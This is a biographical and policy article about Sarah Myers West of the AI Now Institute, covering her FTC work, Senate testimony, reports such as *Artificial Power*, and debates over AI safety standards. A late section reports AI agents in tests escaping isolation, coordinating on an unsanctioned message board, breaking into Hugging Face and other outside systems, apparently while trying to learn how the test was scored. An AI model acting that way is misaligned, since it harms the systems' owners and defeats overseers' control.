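Another complaint was that so many advisers came from AI Now. Fox News found that the FTC had appointed at least five people from the institute, including everyone then listed as a team member. Its donors included George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Ford Foundation. Ethics screening does not address this objection because it covers financial conflicts, not shared opinions. Five people from one small institute could each behave properly and still give an agency a narrow range of advice. In 2024, NetChoice, a trade association for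 technology companies, took up a similar charge from a Republican staff report of the House Oversight Committee, *The Federal Trade Commission Under Chair Lina Khan* (2024), that Khan had given work to consultants from "highly partisan non-profit organizations".

AI Now did not respond to Fox's questions. The American Economic Liberties Project, an antitrust group whose former leader had also gone to the FTC, replied on its own behalf that it was glad to see the agency hire people who were "not former Amazon and Meta lobbyists". That argument partly supports hiring from AI Now too, since people who understand AI well enough to investigate it often work for the companies that make it. In a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz also worried about industry influence, and accused large AI companies of shaping federal policy through staff whom outside funders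 had placed in government. He did not mention West or AI Now.

Fox also noted that the FTC adopted a policy on biometric data about a month after AI Now called for stricter rules in April 2023. The timing is weak evidence of influence, because the agency had probably been drafting its policy for longer than a month and West had already left.

### What remained by 2026

The strategy group disbanded, according to InfluenceWatch, which cites AI Now's 2023 report. The FTC replaced this kind of informal help with a permanent Office of Technology. According to the FTC (2025), the office's experts worked directly with the agency's lawyers on consumer protection and competition.

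Khan left in January 2025 without publishing a proposed version of the privacy rule, which was still at its first stage. Her successors had little interest in reviving it. Chris Mufarrige, the head of consumer protection under President Trump, told The Record that he was "not trying to write rules to remake the economy". He concentrated on children's data and data breaches, and brought no new cases against data brokers.

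The approach in the WW case fared better. The FTC ordered Rite Aid to delete its facial recognition models in 2023, and in 2025 it published a revised children's privacy rule that bars companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Bloomberg Law, in *FTC Enforcement Priorities Take Shape With Resource Cuts in Mind* (2025), expected the agency to keep pursuing cases on children's privacy and inflated claims about AI. Swift reported in *Khan, former FTC officials say they left 'durable blueprint'* (2025) that Khan and her former colleagues believed their wider approach to privacy would also last.

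The White House wanted to undo some of the FTC's AI enforcement. Cybertechmag's *America's AI watchdog is losing its bite* (2025) reported that the administration's AI action plan of July 2025 promised to review the AI-related penalties the FTC had imposed over the previous four years, which included West's time there. That December the commission cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

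## Leading AI Now, from 2022 to December 2026

When West returned to AI Now from the FTC, she was managing director and Kak was executive director. They still had those titles when West testified to the Senate on 13 December 2023. By 5 September 2024, the institute was calling Kak co-executive director in its announcements. Because that post is shared, West almost certainly had the same title by then, although the institute did not use it for her in an announcement until 10 February 2025.

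She also serves on New York's Financial Innovation Advisory Board, the AI working group of the American Association of University Professors, and an OECD group on AI futures, according to her AI Now Institute biography. Tech Policy Press' *Sarah Myers West* also lists research affiliations with Northeastern and Cornell universities.

### How market power becomes political power

In April 2023 West and Kak published *Confronting Tech Power*, AI Now's first landscape report under their leadership. They thought the companies that already dominated the industry would gain most from ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released five months earlier, although many people expected it to disrupt the industry.

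Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can afford to own. Most others rent computing power from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. These companies also sell their own AI, so a start-up often rents from its competitors. They also hold records of what enormous numbers of people search for, buy and write, and can reach those people by adding new products to software they already use. West, Kak and Whittaker stressed this control of distribution in *Make no mistake—AI is owned by Big Tech*, a December 2023 essay for MIT Technology Review.

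Concentrated market power then brings political influence. Profits pay for lobbyists, and governments that see AI as a contest with China start to treat the largest American companies as national assets. The companies can respond to a merger case or a privacy bill by warning that it would help China. If the warning works, they keep the data and market position that made them powerful.

OpenAI's finances fit this account well. West (2026) reports in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* that OpenAI had agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which owns part of it, and $38 billion from Amazon. But OpenAI and Anthropic were small companies in 2022 and have since become serious rivals to the giants. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that anyone could download. Control of the models is therefore less concentrated than control of the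 chips and data centres they run on.

West testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's antitrust subcommittee on 13 December 2023. *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (West, 2023) applied her idea of data capitalism to everyday prices, arguing that a company that knows enough about its customers can charge each of them the most they will pay. She told the senators that the insurer Allstate had used an algorithm to identify customers who would tolerate increases of up to 20 per cent, while others paid 5 per cent more, and that the office supplier Staples charged more where it knew of no competing store nearby. Workers faced a similar problem with their pay, and some rideshare drivers reported that a bonus became harder to reach the closer they got to it.

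Personalised pricing can also lower prices for customers who would otherwise buy nothing. Whether it does harm depends largely on customers' ability to shop elsewhere. The Staples case supports West here, because the company raised prices where customers had little choice. She also warned the senators about "single points of failure". If many lenders rely on one model, a single flaw affects them all, and she thought this could set off a financial crisis.

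Kak had testified to a House subcommittee two months earlier, on 18 October. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (Kak, 2023), she spoke on behalf of both directors, as West later did in the Senate.

### Putting the burden of proof on companies

West asked the senators for more money for the agencies that enforce existing law, fixed limits on harmful uses of AI, and legislation against dominant platforms' gatekeeping power. The most urgent item was a federal privacy law with a strong data minimisation rule, which would let a company collect only the data it needs for a specific purpose. Such a rule would act early, by keeping companies from collecting extra data that they could later use to set prices.

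AI Now had proposed a similar programme that August in *Zero Trust AI Governance*, published with two advocacy groups, Accountable Tech and the Electronic Privacy Information Center. In computer security, a "zero trust" network checks every user and device, including those already inside, and the three groups wanted governments to treat AI companies with the same suspicion. They proposed that regulators start by enforcing existing laws. Legislators would ban some uses outright, such as emotion recognition, and stop the big cloud providers from owning large-scale commercial AI. Companies would have to show at each stage of a system's life that it was not harmful.

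The burden of proof decides most uncertain cases, because a system that nobody has tested properly stays on sale if a regulator has to prove harm, but stays off the market if the company has to prove safety. The groups also had a practical reason for preferring outright bans. A company with good lawyers can argue for years about whether its risk assessment was adequate, but it has less to argue about if the law forbids the product.

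A large company can pay for tests that would bankrupt a small one, so requiring them could protect large companies from competitors, which is the opposite of what West wants. The ban on ownership by cloud providers would partly address this problem, but it would also cut start-ups off from some of the few investors able to pay for large models.

### *Artificial Power* and the cost of the boom

In June 2025 West, Kak and their colleague Kate Brennan published *Artificial Power*. By then the leading AI companies were justifying their spending with the prospect of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The report argues that the promise of AGI makes present costs look trivial, since higher electricity bills seem minor compared with a cure for cancer. It also argues that companies and governments mostly use AI on people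 who have no say in it, such as employees and benefit claimants. Besides the zero-trust rules, it recommends organising workers and communities against harmful projects and developing a plan for innovation that does not start from AI.

*Artificial Power* is right to ask who benefits from AI, but its claim that AI consistently fails the public is too broad. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) found that customer support agents with an AI assistant resolved about 15 per cent more problems an hour, and that the least experienced agents gained most. The study does not settle whether those agents should expect better pay or job cuts, which is the question West would ask.

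The White House published its AI Action Plan the next month. West criticized it as a plan by and for technology billionaires. AI Now had already helped launch a rival, the People's AI Action Plan, on 22 July 2025.

West's second Senate testimony, to the Banking Committee on 11 June 2026, was about how the AI boom was financed. In the first quarter of that year, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent about $131 billion on data centres, 71 per cent more than a year earlier. They had once paid for such projects from revenue but were now borrowing heavily. Some of the debt belonged to separate legal entities created for a single project, so it did not appear on the technology company's balance sheet. AI companies were also investing in and buying from one another. If OpenAI earned too little to pay for the computing it had ordered, its suppliers would lose income they were counting on, and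 their lenders might too.

West traced one route from there to ordinary savers. New York's and Pennsylvania's state pension plans had invested in a fund, run by the investment company Blue Owl, that was financing a Meta data centre in Louisiana. She cited an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion of household wealth, $3 trillion more than the 2008 financial crisis did. American households are much richer now than in 2008, however, so they would lose a smaller share of their wealth. She also cited research suggesting that each $1 trillion fall in share prices cuts consumer spending by about $35 billion. At that rate, a $20 trillion loss would cut spending by about $700 billion, which would still be enough to cause a recession.

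She argued that the public would suffer "whether or not the 'AI bubble' bursts", because the industry's idea of success involves replacing many workers or paying them less. Her evidence for this half of the argument was thinner. Employers blamed AI for 55,000 layoffs in 2025, about 5 per cent of that year's job losses, and she noted that companies have reasons to present ordinary cuts as technological progress. She also said little about what people might gain if the technology worked.

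West told the committee that a bailout of the industry was "arguably already underway" and that Congress should investigate and stop it. Her examples included a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor that would supply Microsoft, and the offer of federal land for data centres. These are subsidies, whereas a bailout usually means rescuing a company that cannot pay its debts. The loan is also tiny beside the roughly $700 billion that the four companies expected to spend in 2026. The term fits better as a warning about the future, because OpenAI's finance chief had called for a government backstop for AI investment in November 2025, though Altman then distanced himself from the idea.

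The Senate Banking Committee's *AI and the American Dream* (2026) lists the other witnesses, who came from a technology trade association and two conservative think tanks. Legis1, a service that covers Congress, described West as the only critic among the witnesses. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026), another witness, pointed the senators to randomised trials and adoption surveys from fields such as software and legal work. West drew on a survey by the consultancy Bain, in which a minority of companies, nearly 40 per cent, said AI had saved them much less than they expected.

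In *TPA Urges Senate Banking Committee to Embrace Pro-Innovation AI Policies* (2026), the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation, urged the committee to deal with real harms through existing law. West also starts from existing law, but she wants to add new prohibitions and far more money for enforcement.

### What companies mean by safety

In 2023 West said that leaders like Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "position accountability right out into the future". That May, Altman had asked Congress to license the most powerful AI systems and signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. West thought executives who talk about a future catastrophe can look responsible while avoiding questions about systems that already deny people loans and homes. In AI Now Institute's *The EU is leading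 the way on AI laws*, she also complained that companies with a record of antitrust trouble were getting "a path to experiment in the wild".

She does not object to all thinking about the future, and she warns of a financial crisis that has not happened. In this case, though, she can name the loans and contracts through which the damage would spread, and an investigator could check them.

West wrote *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) with Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, who had worked on safety at OpenAI. The paper makes the case in engineering terms. In established safety engineering, society sets a risk threshold, the highest level of danger it will accept, and a developer has to show that a system stays below it. Aviation regulators, for instance, expect a failure that would destroy a passenger aircraft to occur no more than about once in a billion flight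 hours. At that rate, a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would average one such failure every ten years.

AI companies' safety policies usually work differently. A company tests whether a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and promises extra safeguards if the model crosses a threshold that the company itself has set. The results show what the model can do, but a hospital or an army can't use them to estimate how often it will fail at a particular job or to decide how many failures are tolerable.

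Khlaaf and West call this substitution "safety revisionism" and worry most about its military effects. Companies and some AI safety groups invoke a race with China to argue for quickly adopting general-purpose models in defence systems. If those models do not have to meet the standards that apply to other military equipment, the armed forces get less reliable systems, which weakens the national security that the policy was meant to protect.

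The older methods do not transfer easily to general-purpose models, because nobody can list all their uses the way engineers can list everything a flight-control computer has to do. Even aviation regulators assess software by how carefully its makers specified and tested it, rather than assigning it a failure rate. Khlaaf and West's argument is therefore strongest for a particular use, such as identifying targets, where testers know the right answer and can count mistakes.

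Many researchers who fear an AI catastrophe deny that their concern draws attention away from present harms. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues discuss social injustice and mass surveillance alongside the loss of human control over AI. They also want developers to carry the burden of proof, citing aviation as a model, a position close to that of *Zero Trust AI Governance*. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction argument in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants who read about existential risk still worried more about immediate harms. This is good evidence about the public, but West's complaint is mainly about companies and legislators, whom the experiments did not cover.

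The argument intensified in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that people building advanced AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, agreed with the warning and put the chance of disaster above 10 per cent, as the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reported. Khlaaf told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, a remark the AI Now Institute lists among its press coverage. She is right that nobody can calculate Hubinger's figure from a record of failures. But the standard she and West defend requires the developer to prove that a system is safe, rather than critics to prove that it is dangerous. A company whose own senior scientist puts the risk of disaster above 10 per cent has hardly met that standard.

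Groups such as the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, object to both West's side and the pessimists because they think strict rules would slow useful progress. If an AI system finds tumours that doctors miss, for example, some patients will die while a regulator checks it. The objection is weaker against a ban on emotion recognition, because little benefit would be lost.

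### When AI agents broke into other companies' systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

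Khlaaf saw the Hugging Face attack as a failure of ordinary security engineering. She told Bloomberg that such engineering would have stopped the agents well before they reached the company's data. Reboot Democracy's *The Halitosis of Our Times* similarly blamed a chain of poor human decisions. The facts support both accounts of how the agents got out. They also support West's view that companies should not be the only judges of their own precautions, because these companies were running the tests under their own rules.

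Poor isolation would not explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged its own models' behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. These cases make it hard to call loss of control purely speculative. They fall far short of extinction, but they give investigators a record to examine, which Khlaaf had asked for.

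The incidents also partly support and partly weaken the Center for Data Innovation's position. Isolating a test properly costs little compared with training a model, so this kind of safety need not slow progress much. Yet the companies had strong reasons to take such precautions voluntarily and still failed to.

### West's public statements in 2026

West was in the news often that autumn. She told CNBC on 29 August, in remarks reproduced in AI Now Institute's *Tech backlash reaches fever pitch as AI angst collides with social media*, that many people did not want the future AI executives described. She thought it would be "tremendously misguided" for the industry to treat this as a public relations problem.

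By mid-September technology leaders were calling for AI development to slow down. According to the AI Now Institute, West told the Guardian that executives were warning about the dangers of their technology while cutting investment in basic security. The break-ins show that security was poor, but not that spending on it had fallen. She told Al Jazeera that nobody benefits from an unregulated sector in a "race to the bottom", and argued on Bloomberg for specifying the actual risks so that people could reduce them. These remarks fit her 2023 position. She wants rules that bind every company, because a company can abandon a promise to slow down whenever it wishes.

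On 8 October she appeared on C-SPAN's *Washington Journal* to discuss how governments should regulate AI. The other guest was Jennifer Huddleston, who has written on technology policy for the libertarian Cato Institute.

Eleven days later AI Now and More Perfect Union, a media organisation that covers labour issues, held the People's AI Assembly in New York. The city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, urged people to resist the idea that AI's rapid spread was inevitable, and backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium on data centres. Lina Khan, West's former boss at the FTC, also attended, as did the writers Naomi Klein, Arundhati Roy and Karen Hao. West co-directs AI Now, so she probably had some part in the decision to hold the event. But the coverage listed in AI Now Institute's *Press* does not name her among the speakers, and their remarks are not evidence of her own views.
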